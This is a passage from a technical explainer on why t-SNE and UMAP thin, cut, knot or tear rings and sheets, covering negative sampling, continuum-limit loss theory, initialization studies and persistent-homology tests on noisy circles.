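It is harder to say how much more of the width standard t-SNE would keep. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, show that negative sampling in effect fixes t-SNE's total $Z$ at the number of pairs divided by $m$. A larger total requires larger similarities, and so shorter distances between linked points. For 70,000 points this fixed total is about $7{,}000n$, while t-SNE's own total usually ends between $50n$ and $100n$, so UMAP's layout is much tighter. For 1,000 points the fixed total is only about $100n$. The two methods' layouts may therefore be more alike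 on the small ring than on large datasets, and t-SNE may not draw the width correctly.

### Current software

Damrich and Hamprecht studied version 0.5.0 of umap-learn. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ibUMAP*, audited version 0.5.12 and found that it still draws random points and still moves only one point in each repelling pair. Its ratio of repulsion to attraction is $m/2n$, which matches the count above. They also describe cuML, the main version for graphics processors, as a sampled pipeline. The graphics-processor version that Jung and Jo (2026) presented in *GPUMAP* in November 2026 uses sampling too.

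Replacing the random draws does not by itself restore the ring's width. Chen and colleagues compute the repulsion from all points but deliberately keep the old balance between attraction and repulsion, and they warn against reading the area or compactness of their layouts as density in the data. *Deterministic Temporal Embedding for Calcium Imaging Trace Extraction* (2026) describes another deterministic method, which scales the repulsion so that its total weight equals that of the attraction. For 1,000 points with $d_i=3.9$, the repulsion weight per unlinked pair would be about 0.004, lower than in UMAP.

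### Reading a thin curve

A thin curve in a UMAP plot is therefore not evidence that the data are one-dimensional. A flat band gives nearly the same picture as a circle, even when UMAP could reproduce the band by leaving the points where they are. The loop may well be real, as it was in this test, but the plot can lose a second coordinate that varies across the band, such as the distance from the centre.

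The thickness of the line also depends on settings unrelated to the data. UMAP shrinks its step size to zero over the run. Islam and Fleischer (2025), in *The Shape of Attraction in UMAP*, show that with large steps an attractive update can overshoot and leave two very close points further apart than before. At the full default step size, this happens to points less than 1.07 apart. When they kept the step size constant on MNIST, the average layout distance between neighbouring points was 1.71 instead of 0.56. Böhm and colleagues got larger layouts, with less empty space between clusters, by raising $m$ from 5 to 500 and then 2,000. If a curve thickens under such changes, its thinness was at least partly due to the settings.

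It is better to measure the width in the ambient space than to adjust $m$ until the plotted width looks right, since that adjustment requires knowing the true width. One can run PCA on only the points from a short stretch of the curve to compare how far they spread along it and across it. If the second direction has much more variance than noise and the curve's slight bend would produce, the data have a width that the plot does not show.

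## Why a connected curve or surface gets cut

A Swiss roll or a straight line, unlike a torus, can be drawn in two dimensions without cuts or overlaps. When t-SNE or UMAP cuts the roll or the line, the cause is the method, its settings or the sample, not the shape.

### A Swiss roll in pieces

The Swiss roll mentioned earlier is from *Understanding and Improving UMAP with Geometric and Topological Priors*, by Li and Zhang. Standard UMAP broke it into several pieces but left the local structure within each largely intact. Both t-SNE and UMAP also fragmented a noiseless S-shaped sheet. Li and Zhang list ordinary settings for their comparisons, with perplexities from 10 to 40 and 10 to 20 neighbours. They do not give the number of points in the Swiss roll, so it is hard to tell whether its graph was sound, because fifteen neighbours, as we saw, are safe with 5,000 points but not with 100.

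### Is the neighbour graph to blame?

Li and Zhang argue that the cuts come from the graph and probably not from the optimisation. Their evidence is that the Swiss roll stayed largely in one piece after they changed the weights of the graph's links. For each link they compute the Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the distance between the two linked points with the average distance one would have to move the first point's neighbours to match the second's. The curvature is negative if the neighbourhoods are further apart than the points, which is typical of a bottleneck. Li and Zhang strengthen links with negative curvature, provided the two points share enough neighbours, and weaken links with positive curvature.

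This shows that changing the weights can prevent a cut, but not that the original graph had a break in it. At the strength setting of 2 that Li and Zhang normally use, a link of weight 0.2 rises to 0.81 if its curvature is −0.5 and falls to 0.06 if its curvature is +0.5. Two links that used to pull equally hard now differ by a factor of 13. A change that large could hold a sheet together against the repulsion even if the original graph had no missing links.

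But damage to the graph can cause cuts. Li and Zhang multiply a link's weight by 0.00001 if its curvature is negative and the overlap between its two ends' neighbours is below a threshold. The overlap is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of points that neighbour either end. On the S-shaped sheet, a threshold of 0.15 or 0.2 gave a continuous picture, while 0.3 or 0.5 removed real links and broke the sheet up.

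Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, use negative curvature for the opposite purpose, to find and delete shortcuts, the false links that noise creates between distant parts of a manifold. Their curvature scale runs from −2 to 1, and they prove that the probability that all shortcuts have a curvature of −1 or less approaches 1 as the noise shrinks to zero. Genuine links can have very negative curvature too, so they set aside all links with very negative curvature, measure the shortest path between each one's ends through the remaining links, and delete the link only if that path is long. Curvature alone can't distinguish a link in a narrow part of the sheet from a false link to the next turn, so a method that relies only on curvature will sometimes strengthen false links or delete genuine ones.

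### A line that came apart without a gap in its graph

A simpler experiment by Calder and colleagues helps separate the two causes. They placed 2,500 points on a straight interval and used t-SNE to draw them in one dimension, so it only had to keep them in order and space them out. 80% of the points lay in two bell-shaped clumps, which coincided, overlapped or stood apart depending on the run, and the other 20% were spread along the whole interval.

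Each point's reach was wider where the data were sparser, and it always covered at least about twelve average local gaps on either side. By the earlier formula for random gaps, such a graph has about a 2% chance of even one break. Any cuts must therefore come from the second stage.

Calder and colleagues ran 100,000 steps of gradient descent from three different starts:

| Starting layout | Result | Fall in the loss during the run |
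|---|---|---|
| Random positions | many jumps, some reversing direction | about 30% |
| The original positions | correct order, with a number of gaps | 1–2% |
| The optimum predicted by theory | close to the prediction, without large jumps | under 0.2% |

The random start ended with a much higher loss than the others. In the second row, the points began in exactly the right order on a line of the right shape, and t-SNE still opened gaps in it. The final loss was only about 0.3% higher than in the third row, so a line with several cuts was almost as good by this measure as the best layout found.

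### Why a cut costs so little

The predicted optimum comes from a continuum limit, a formula that the t-SNE loss approaches as the number of points grows and the reach of each point shrinks. It describes a map $T$ that sends every position in the data to a position in the layout, after a suitable rescaling of the layout. In one dimension, for a map that keeps the points in order, it depends only on the local stretching $u(x)=T'(x)$:

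$$E=\int \Phi(\sigma u)\,\rho\,dx\;+\;\ln\int\frac{\rho^2}{u}\,dx$$

Here $\rho$ is the density of the data and $\sigma$ describes how the reach varies from place to place. The first term, the attraction, grows with stretching, and the second, the repulsion, falls as the points spread out. Calder and colleagues give $\Phi(u)=\ln(1+u^2)$ as the typical form of the attraction. For evenly spread points on an interval of length 1, with $\sigma=1$, stretching them uniformly by a factor of $u$ gives a loss of $\ln(1+u^2)-\ln u$, which is lowest at $u=1$.

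Because of the logarithm, a cut adds little attraction. Suppose we stretch one short piece of the line in this layout to open a gap of length 1, as long as the whole drawn line. The shorter the piece, the closer the result is to a clean cut. The table compares the added attraction with that of SNE, t-SNE's predecessor, in which attraction grows with the square of the stretching.

| Length of the stretched piece | Added attraction, t-SNE | Added attraction, SNE |
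|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0.085 | 102 |
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 1,002 |

As a cut in a line gets sharper, the loss it adds grows without limit in SNE but falls toward zero in t-SNE. This difference comes from the heavy tail of t-SNE's layout similarity, which also relieves crowding.

Calder and colleagues prove that the one-dimensional formula has exactly one smooth minimiser, apart from shifting or mirroring the layout. They also prove that after adding any finite number of jumps to this minimiser, one can approximate the result arbitrarily closely with smooth maps whose loss approaches the minimum. In this sense, infinitely many discontinuous layouts are equally good. The comparison uses smooth maps because the formula does not apply directly to a map with a jump, where the stretching is infinite.

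### When the data have more dimensions than the picture

If the data fill a region with more dimensions than the picture, the limiting loss has no minimum. For example, projecting a solid cube onto a square puts points from different depths on top of each other, and the repulsion term penalises this crowding. If we instead slice the cube into $k$ slabs by depth and lay their images side by side, the density in the picture falls by a factor of about $k$, and the repulsion term decreases by about $\ln k$. The map has to jump from one slab to the next, but Calder and colleagues show that the total amount these jumps add to the loss stays bounded if the transitions are thin enough. The loss therefore decreases without limit as $k$ grows.

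In practice t-SNE does not shred a cube into endless slabs. Doubling the number of slabs lowers the loss by only 0.69, and gradient descent is unlikely to find such an elaborate arrangement. Real graphs also have a finite reach $h$. A cut then separates all the linked pairs that lie across it, however thin the transition. Calder and colleagues prove that in their construction the attraction is at least some constant times

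$$k\,h\,\ln(1+h^{-2}),$$

which grows in proportion to the number of slabs, while the gain from repulsion grows only like $\ln k$. At some point another cut no longer pays. If the unknown constant were 1, this would happen at about 11 slabs for a reach of 0.01 and about 2 for a reach of 0.1. The actual numbers will differ, but a longer reach should mean fewer cuts.

These theorems apply only when the data fill a region with a density that never drops to zero, and when the number of neighbours per point grows faster than $\ln n$ while its share of the data shrinks to zero. The convergence result covers only the loss of smooth maps. It is not known whether the layouts that minimise the actual loss also converge, even on a line.

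The theory does not fully cover the Swiss roll. If the reach is too short to link neighbouring layers of the roll, the problem is to map a two-dimensional sheet to a two-dimensional picture, and Calder and colleagues leave open whether a minimiser exists when both dimensions are two. Noise that thickens the sheet would turn it into a three-dimensional slab, for which the limiting loss has no minimiser. The analysis also excludes a ring drawn in a plane, because it assumes that the drawn points have a density per unit area, which a thin curve lacks. Nor does it cover UMAP, whose limit Calder and colleagues leave to future work. For these cases the logarithm explains how a cut can add little to the loss, but there is no theorem on how many cuts to expect.

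### Sliding one point across a gap

The continuum limit describes whole layouts, while Liu, Ma and Zhong examine how a single point behaves in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*. Their analysis also explains why a gap stays open once it has formed.

Since t-SNE has no formula for new points, one cannot strictly ask whether it is continuous. Liu and colleagues get around this with a leave-one-out map. They freeze a finished layout, add one new data point $x$, compute its weights $p_j(x)$ to the existing points, and move only the new point until the loss is as low as possible. In t-SNE its position is

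$$f(x)=\arg\min_y\left[2\sum_j p_j(x)\ln\!\big(1+|y-y_j|^2\big)+\ln\!\Big(Z+2\sum_j\frac{1}{1+|y-y_j|^2}\Big)\right],$$

where $y_j$ are the frozen positions and $Z$ is the total similarity among them. This gives every place in the data space a place in the picture. It assumes that adding or changing one point hardly moves the others, which is reasonable for a large layout but would fail if many points moved at once. The map also belongs to one particular layout, and a new run of t-SNE has a new map.

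Their main example uses data that are already two-dimensional, so it needs no dimension reduction. They drew 500 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in the plane and ran t-SNE on them at perplexities 5 and 50. They then moved a new point $x(t)$ through the data as $t$ increased from 0 to 1. Between $t=0.47$ and $t=0.48$, the lowest point of the loss switched from one valley to another, and the new point's position in the layout jumped with it, even though the data have no gap there.

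A small calculation without repulsion shows why there are two valleys. Suppose the layout has two groups, at distance $a$ to the left and right of the origin, and the new point divides its weight equally between them. With $a=5$, the average of $\ln(1+r^2)$ is 3.26 if the point sits in the middle and 2.31 if it sits on top of either group, so joining one group is better than staying halfway between them. With ordinary springs, whose energy grows as $r^2$, the averages would be 25 in the middle and 50 at either group, and the point would settle in the middle.

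The second derivatives of the average at the midpoint are

$$\frac{2(1-a^2)}{(1+a^2)^2}\ \text{ along the line between the groups,}\qquad \frac{2}{1+a^2}\ \text{ at right angles to it.}$$

For $a>1$ the first is negative and the second positive. The midpoint is therefore a saddle, where the loss falls towards each group but rises to either side of the line between them. A point that starts there will slide into one of the groups. Repulsion from the groups pushes the point back towards the middle, but its effect on the curvature fades as $1/a^4$, while that of attraction fades as $1/a^2$. Liu and colleagues prove a saddle-point theorem for the one-point loss when the layout has two well-separated groups.

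The same thing should happen at a cut in a Swiss roll. Once the two sides are far enough apart in the layout, a point from the middle of the sheet has no stable position between them. It moves to one side, which makes the edge look sharp and the gap look empty.

### Two kinds of jump and two scores

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of discontinuity. An overconfidence-inducing discontinuity is the long jump between groups just described. It moves points with mixed membership to the boundary of one cluster or the other, which makes the clusters look tighter and better separated than they are. A fracture-inducing discontinuity is smaller. When the new point moved through the data at a steady speed, its position in the layout sometimes stopped in one small valley and then jumped to the next. Points collect in these valleys and form false sub-clusters.

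The formula for the saddle suggests that the small valleys arise when a point has only two or three strong neighbours and they lie more than 2 units apart in the layout, because each neighbour then creates its own dip in the loss. With many neighbours the dips overlap and smooth one another out, so fragments of this kind are a problem at low perplexity.

Liu and colleagues offer one score for each kind. The perturbation score shifts a data point $x_i$ by a moderate amount $\delta$ in several directions and records the largest resulting move in the layout:

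$$s_{\text{pert}}(x_i)=\max_\delta\,|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)|.$$

The singularity score uses the matrix $H_i$ of second derivatives of the one-point loss at the point's current position. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue,

$$s_{\text{sing}}(x_i)=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}(H_i)}.$$

A small eigenvalue means the bottom of the valley is nearly flat in some direction, so a tiny change in the data can move the point a long way.

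The singularity score is less suited to a long cut. A point on the edge of a cut can have a low singularity score because it sits in a steep, stable minimum of the loss, even though a modest shift along the sheet would send it to the other piece. The perturbation score detects such a point if the shift is large enough to reach the jump. Neither score shows which layout is right, but both mark points whose position depends on small details, so a reader can be suspicious of a gap lined with them.

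### What a higher perplexity can repair

A higher perplexity can rejoin small fragments because more links cross any possible cut. On an evenly sampled curve, the total weight of the links crossing a given point grows roughly in proportion to the perplexity, so raising the perplexity from 5 to 30 multiplies that weight by about six. On a surface, the distance the links span grows only with the square root of the perplexity, so the same increase multiplies the weight across each unit length of a cut by about 2.4. Surfaces should therefore be harder to rejoin than curves by raising the perplexity.

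Long cuts are harder to remove. The two valleys exist because the pieces are far apart in the layout, and a wider bandwidth in the data removes them only if it also brings the pieces together. On a Swiss roll, a much higher perplexity also adds links between turns. With 1,000 points on the roll described earlier, perplexity 30 gives a point on the next turn about a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a very close neighbour. Perplexity 150 gives it roughly a tenth, which could merge the turns instead of tearing the roll.

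Changing the perplexity also can't make the width of a gap meaningful. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows a t-SNE plot with two clear clusters made from data whose pairwise distances are nearly all the same. This is possible because adding the same amount to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction $p_{j|i}$ by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 1 within two groups and 4 between them. After adding 10,000 to each, the distances are 100.005 and 100.020, but the weights, and therefore the plot, are the same as before at any perplexity.

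A useful way to find out whether a gap in a plot is a tear is to count the links in the neighbour graph that cross it. On the evenly sampled circle with UMAP's default of 15 neighbours, 28 links cross any place on the ring. If 28 links cross a gap in the plot, the layout has cut the ring there. If no links cross it, the gap was already in the graph, and the next step is to check whether a larger neighbourhood would close it.

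## How the starting layout decides whether a circle closes

t-SNE and UMAP can start from a random layout or from a rough picture that a simpler method has computed from the data. In Calder and colleagues' experiment with a straight line, the result had many more jumps after a random start than after a start in the right order. For a circle, the starting layout can determine whether the final picture shows a simple loop.

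### One circle, four runs

In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) sampled 7,000 points from a circle and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one thousandth of the radius. They kept every setting except the initialization at its default.

| Method | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE | random | a knot |
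| t-SNE | PCA | a circle |
| UMAP | random | a tangled web with several tears |
| UMAP | Laplacian eigenmaps | a circle |

The neighbour graph is unlikely to be why a circle fails to close, because it does not depend on the starting layout. By the earlier formula for random gaps, a graph of 7,000 points with UMAP's default of 15 neighbours has only about a 3% chance of even one break. The noise is slightly larger than the average spacing between points, so it changes the order of each point's closest neighbours. But a point's links reach about six times as far along the ring as the noise spreads the points across it, so the graph is still essentially a ring.

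Kobak and Linderman show one picture for each combination, so the test gives no failure rate for random starts.

### A ring caught as a figure of eight

They argue this happens because gradient descent "only pulls close neighbors together" and depends little on the overall arrangement. The clock face shows how a ring can get stuck this way.

The twelve points can be drawn as a figure of eight, with 3 and 9 at the crossing. The upper loop correctly contains 10, 11, 12, 1 and 2, but the lower loop is reversed, with 4 and 5 on the left and 7 and 8 on the right. All twelve neighbouring pairs are still side by side, so attraction has almost nothing to correct.

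Swapping 4 with 8 and 5 with 7 would restore the ring, but gradient descent moves in small steps that lower the loss. Moving 4 alone takes it away from 5 and puts it next to 8, which raises the loss. Moving all four points together puts 4 on top of 8 and 5 on top of 7 halfway through, and repulsion resists that. Repulsion doesn't open the crossing either, because point 3 sits in the middle of the other strand with the same number of points on each side, so their pushes cancel.

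With 7,000 points, each loop contains thousands, and a point's links reach only about a thousandth of the way round the ring. Links connect the two sides of each loop only at its far end.

### Why Laplacian eigenmaps draw a ring

As we saw, Laplacian eigenmaps use the coordinates that change most slowly between linked points, which on a ring are a cosine and a sine. To derive this, number the points of the ring from 0 to $n-1$ and link each one to the next with weight 1. For any coordinate $f$, the graph Laplacian $L$ compares each point with its two neighbours:

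$$(Lf)_j = 2f_j - f_{j-1} - f_{j+1}$$

The method uses the eigenvectors of $L$, the coordinates for which $Lf=\lambda f$, and picks those with the smallest eigenvalues $\lambda$. Try a wave that completes $k$ cycles round the ring, $f_j=\cos(2\pi kj/n)$. Because $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b)=2\cos a\cos b$,

$$(Lf)_j=\lambda_k f_j,\qquad \lambda_k=2-2\cos(2\pi k/n).$$

A sine wave gives the same eigenvalue. For $k=0$ the wave is constant and its eigenvalue is 0. It gives every point the same coordinate, so the method discards it. The next smallest eigenvalue belongs to $k=1$, which has both a cosine and a sine. With these as the horizontal and vertical coordinates, point $j$ lands at

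$$\big(\cos(2\pi j/n),\ \sin(2\pi j/n)\big),$$

which is a circle with the points in the right order. On the clock face the eigenvalue is 0.27 for one wave, 1 for two waves and 4 for six.

UMAP's graph also links points two to seven steps apart, with smaller weights. On an evenly spaced ring, the same identity applies to each of these links, so they change the eigenvalues but not the waves. The wave that completes one cycle around the ring still has the smallest nonzero eigenvalue because all the links are short.

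The derivation depends on the ring being complete. If the graph has one break, it is a chain whose two slowest waves are $\cos\varphi$ and $\cos 2\varphi$, with $\varphi$ running from 0 to $\pi$ along the chain. Since $\cos 2\varphi=2\cos^2\varphi-1$, these waves give a starting layout shaped like a parabola, with its ends far apart. A PCA starting layout doesn't use the graph, so it would still show the circle with a small gap.

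### Why a random start ends in a knot

A random start contains all of these waves in roughly equal amounts, and attraction removes the short ones first, at a speed that depends on the step size. If we ignore repulsion and momentum, one step of early exaggeration from a very small layout moves each point of an evenly spaced ring to the weighted average of its neighbours. This holds for 7,000 points with the current defaults in scikit-learn's *TSNE* and openTSNE.

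Each averaging multiplies a wave with $k$ cycles by about

$$\exp\!\left[-\tfrac12\left(\frac{2\pi k\sigma}{n}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the bandwidth in spacings, about 7.5 at perplexity 30. The table applies this factor for the 250 steps of early exaggeration.

| Cycles round the ring | Share of the wave left after 250 averagings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 10% |
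| 50 | less than a millionth |

Momentum, which carries each step's motion into the next, can make this up to five times as effective, but about half of the five-cycle wave would still remain. The percentages are only a guide, since repulsion changes the shape once the layout has grown. They still account for the knot, because mixing the slowest ten or so waves in random proportions gives a smooth closed curve that crosses itself repeatedly. The figure of eight is a simple case, with one cycle in one coordinate and two in the other.

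The same calculation suggests that small rings are much more likely to close from a random start. On a ring of 200 points at perplexity 30, 250 averagings would shrink the two-cycle wave to about a billionth of the one-cycle wave, if they started equal. A random start that closes a small ring may therefore still fail on a large one.

Kobak and Linderman give UMAP's random start a span of 20, while t-SNE's starting positions have a standard deviation of only 0.0001. In UMAP, neighbours on the ring would then begin about 10 units apart on average. At that distance the heavy-tailed attraction is weak, so pieces of the ring can settle in different places before they join. This may be why UMAP tore the circle while t-SNE only knotted it.

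### When a PCA start misses the circle

For a clean circle, the PCA starting layout is already a circle, only much smaller. Kobak and Linderman note that PCA and Laplacian eigenmaps give the same start for their data. The two successful runs therefore show only that t-SNE and UMAP can preserve a circle already present in the starting layout. That is still a useful result, because t-SNE opened gaps in Calder and colleagues' line even when the points began in the right order.

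PCA can also give a bad start for a perfectly good ring. Take the closed curve

$$x(\theta)=(3\cos2\theta,\ 3\sin2\theta,\ \cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

The first two coordinates each have a variance of 4.5 and the last two a variance of 0.5, so PCA keeps the first two, which account for 90% of the total. In that plane the curve goes round a circle twice. The points at $\theta$ and $\theta+180°$ coincide there, although they are 2 units apart in the data.

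The neighbour graph does not have this fault. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, adjacent points are 0.038 apart and UMAP's default links reach only 0.27, so none of them joins the two turns. Laplacian eigenmaps would therefore give a simple circle as the starting layout. From the PCA start, a small disturbance would let repulsion push the two strands apart, but a curve that winds twice round the same centre in a plane must cross itself. Removing that crossing means closing up a whole loop, so the crossing would probably remain, as in the figure of eight.

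A circle can also appear edge-on in a PCA start, as Gupta and colleagues' weekday circle would.

The starting layout is therefore worth plotting next to the finished one. If a PCA start already shows the ring, the t-SNE plot adds little evidence. A ring that closes from several random starts is stronger evidence, because nothing in the starting positions favoured it. A ring that fails to close from a random start is only weak evidence against a circle, since even a perfect circle can fail this way.

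### The dispute over UMAP's global structure

Kobak and Linderman were replying to Becht and colleagues, who argued in 2019 that UMAP preserves the global structure of cell data better than t-SNE and gives more consistent results across runs. In their comparison, Becht and colleagues started the t-SNE programs from random layouts and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps.

To separate the two effects, Kobak and Linderman reran the comparison, starting UMAP from a random layout and t-SNE from a PCA layout. They used the same three datasets, of 320,000 to 820,000 cells, and the same two scores. The first score is the correlation between distances in the data and in the layout, and the second measures how well layouts of random subsamples agree with the layout of the full dataset.

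| Score and dataset | UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps | t-SNE from PCA | UMAP from random | t-SNE from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances preserved, first dataset | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Distances preserved, second dataset | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Distances preserved, third dataset | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Agreement across subsamples, first dataset | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
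| Agreement across subsamples, second dataset | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Agreement across subsamples, third dataset | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

Averaged over the datasets, replacing a random start with a non-random one raises the distance score by about 0.2 for either method. Switching methods with the same kind of start changes it by about 0.02. This is good evidence against Becht and colleagues' explanation, and Kobak and Linderman conclude that there was no evidence of an advantage for UMAP itself.

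The comparison doesn't show which method is better from the same informed start, because it didn't include UMAP started from PCA or t-SNE started from Laplacian eigenmaps. The large gap on the third dataset, 0.49 against 0.92, could come from the starts rather than the methods. A high agreement score also partly reflects the start, since PCA gives nearly the same axes for any large random subsample.

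openTSNE's *Preserving global structure*, a guide for users, shows a similar effect on 44,808 cells. With a random start, t-SNE put cells of one type at both the top and the bottom of the plot and cells of another at both the left and the right. A PCA start improved this.

McInnes and colleagues still say in the introduction to their software that UMAP often preserves some aspects of global structure better than "most implementations of t-SNE". That claim was easier to defend when t-SNE programs usually started from a random layout.

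### Which start the software uses now

Kobak and Linderman argued that both methods should use an informed start by default, and the main programs now do. Scikit-learn switched its default start for t-SNE to PCA in version 1.2. openTSNE also uses PCA, or Laplacian eigenmaps if it is given only a table of distances or a ready-made graph. uwot, an R version of UMAP, starts from Laplacian eigenmaps, or from PCA if the graph is in several pieces. Older t-SNE plots may well come from random starts, so it is worth checking which program and version produced them.

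In McInnes's current code for the Python package umap-learn, the default starting layout is "auto", which for now still means Laplacian eigenmaps. The code then stretches each axis of the starting layout separately to run from 0 to 10. If a user chooses a PCA start that is a long oval, this stretching turns it into a circle, so a round final ring is no evidence that the data are round.

According to a warning in the code, a future release will switch to a "recursive" start and a different optimiser, which will change the layouts. Users can already choose both. The recursive start repeatedly merges linked points into groups, lays out the resulting small graph, and expands it again. This should suit rings, because small rings are the easiest to untangle, and at the default ratio of about four to one, three rounds of merging shrink a ring of 7,000 points to about 109 groups. But Kobak and Linderman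 tested version 0.4.6, from July 2020, so confirming this would require repeating the circle test with the recursive start.

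## Circles in high-dimensional noise and in photographs of turning objects

The circles in the previous section had noise of only a thousandth of the radius. Neural network activations that contain a ring also vary along hundreds or thousands of other directions. In the weekday prompts of Gupta and colleagues, 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Although this variation isn't random, it hides a weekday ring much as noise would, because it changes the distances between points for reasons unrelated to the day.

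### Finding a loop from distances alone

Persistent homology detects loops from a table of distances, so it can score many layouts without anyone looking at them. As a distance threshold $\tau$ rises from zero, the method links every pair of points closer than $\tau$ and fills in every triangle whose three sides are present. A loop's birth is the value of $\tau$ at which links first close it, its death is the value at which triangles have filled it in, and its persistence is death minus birth. A loop is probably part of the shape if its persistence is high, and probably an accident of sampling if it is low.

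On a clock face of radius 1, adjacent numbers are 0.52 apart, so the ring is born at 0.52. It dies at 1.73, when triangles such as 12–4–8 appear and fill the middle, giving it a persistence of 1.21. Four more points, placed well away from the clock at the corners of a square with sides of 0.6, form a second loop. This loop is born at 0.6 and dies at 0.85, when the diagonals appear, so its persistence is only 0.25.

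In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak turn this into a hole detection score. If the data should contain $m$ holes, and $p_m$ is the $m$-th largest persistence, the score is

$$s_m=\frac{p_m-p_{m+1}}{p_m}.$$

For the clock and the square, with one ring expected, the score is $s_1=(1.21-0.25)/1.21=0.79$. Without the square, it is 1. A score near 0 means the expected ring does not stand out from the next loop. The score is also set to 0 if every loop dies before $\tau$ reaches 1.25 times its value at birth, because a few very brief loops could otherwise produce a high score by chance. A high score means the method found the right number of prominent loops, but they may not be the right ones.

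### A circle in fifty dimensions

Damrich, Berens and Kobak tested five shapes: a circle of radius 1, two linked circles, a pinched ring called "eyeglasses", a sphere and a torus. They took 1,000 points from each, placed them in spaces of up to 50 dimensions, and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of up to 0.35 to every coordinate. They ran persistent homology on the straight-line distances, on distances computed from the neighbour graph, and on distances within t-SNE and UMAP layouts. Each score is an average over three random seeds at the method's best setting, and choosing settings this way requires knowing the true shape.

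In two dimensions, nearly every method found the circle at most noise levels. In 50 dimensions, the score for straight-line distances fell to zero at about $\sigma=0.2$, but the t-SNE and UMAP layouts still scored very well. At $\sigma=0.25$, both layouts showed a clear loop.

The expected squared distance between two noisy points explains why the straight-line distances failed. If the points were $\delta$ apart before the noise, and the space has $d$ dimensions, it is

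$$E(\Delta^2)=\delta^2+2\sigma^2 d.$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $d=50$, the second term is 6.25. The typical distances are then:

| Positions on the circle | Distance without noise | Typical distance with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Almost the same place | 0 | 2.5 |
| A quarter-turn apart | 1.41 | 2.87 |
| Opposite | 2 | 3.20 |

Noise alone puts two points about 2.5 apart, more than the circle's diameter. On a clean, densely sampled circle, the loop is born at a distance of nearly 0 and dies at 1.73. After noise is added, points that were those distances apart are typically 2.5 and 3.04 apart, so the gap between birth and death is small. This is only a rough guide, since the actual births and deaths depend on the shortest links.

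Failure has a different cause in two dimensions, where strong noise moves some points into the middle of the circle and the loop fills in early. In 50 dimensions, the middle stays empty, but the loop forms late because no two points are close together.

### Why near neighbours still carry the shape

The noise adds the same 6.25, on average, to every squared distance. As we saw with exaggerated clusters, adding a constant to all squared distances leaves t-SNE's weights unchanged. UMAP removes much of it too, by subtracting the distance to the nearest neighbour. What can still damage the neighbour graph is the scatter around the average. The variance of the squared distance is

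$$\text{Var}(\Delta^2)=8\sigma^4 d+8\sigma^2\delta^2,$$

which gives a standard deviation of 1.25 for points that started in the same place and 1.89 for opposite points. Their average squared distances differ by 4. If we treat the scatter as a bell curve, a point from next door comes out nearer than a point from the opposite side about 97% of the time.

The graph keeps only each point's 15 nearest neighbours out of 1,000 points, which makes the selection stricter. By a rough calculation, about 80% of these neighbours lie within 45 degrees of the point along the circle, compared with 25% for a random choice, and one or two per cent lie on the far half. The graph is therefore a thick, untidy ring with a few links across it.

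This protection weakens as dimensions are added, because the difference of 4 stays the same while the scatter grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions with the same $\sigma$, the standard deviation for neighboring points would be 4.9, larger than the difference the graph depends on. Damrich, Berens and Kobak found that even their best methods eventually failed, though only with more than ten times as many dimensions as it took for straight-line distances to fail. Success in 50 dimensions therefore does not carry over to a language model unless the model's noise per direction is much smaller.

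For a flat circle with noise that is equal in every direction, PCA is a simpler remedy. The two directions in the circle's plane each have a variance of $0.5+0.06$, and every other direction has a variance of 0.06, so PCA finds the right plane. Noise alone separates two points by about 0.5 in that plane, compared with 2.5 in the full space. On the circle, persistent homology after PCA did about as well as the best graph-based method. But it did worse on the linked circles and the eyeglasses, and it depends on keeping the right number of components.

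The good UMAP results may be partly due to initialization, because those runs started from a PCA layout that already showed the ring. t-SNE tore the circle with one random seed at $\sigma=0.25$.

A little noise can improve the embedding. On a noiseless circle, t-SNE at perplexity 8 drew a loop with false bends. Persistent homology found extra loops where two bends came close together, so the score dropped even though the loop was closed. Adding a little noise made the links less regular, and the bends disappeared.

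### Stray links and random walks

Shortest-path distances through the neighbour graph improved only modestly on straight-line distances, probably because one stray link can create a shortcut across the whole ring. Distances computed directly from t-SNE's and UMAP's graph weights did little better. The layouts scored much higher than the graphs they were built from, probably because all of a point's links pull on it at once, and the many correct links outweigh a few stray ones.

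Spectral distances use the same principle without drawing a picture. One of them, effective resistance, treats each link as an electrical resistor and measures the resistance between two points. Many parallel routes make the resistance low, and a single extra route changes it less than it changes the shortest path. On the evenly spaced circle of 1,000 points from earlier, with UMAP's default number of neighbours and a resistance of 1 for every link, opposite points are 72 steps apart by the shortest route, and the resistance between them is about 1.9. One stray link joining them cuts the route to a single step but lowers the resistance only to about 0.65.

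The diffusion distance, another spectral distance, compares where random walkers starting from two points are likely to be after a fixed number of steps. Each step multiplies a wave with eigenvalue $\mu$, of the kind Laplacian eigenmaps use, by $1-\mu$. After enough steps, mainly the slowest waves remain, and these trace the ring. Van der Maaten and Hinton had already used random walks in a variant of t-SNE in 2008 for much the same reason, since averaging over all paths makes the weights less sensitive to a single noisy point that bridges two distant regions.

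On the noisy circle, the spectral distances scored almost perfectly up to about $\sigma=0.3$. Effective resistance needed a correction to do this and failed at very low noise without it, because on a large graph the uncorrected distance depends almost entirely on how many links each of the two points has.

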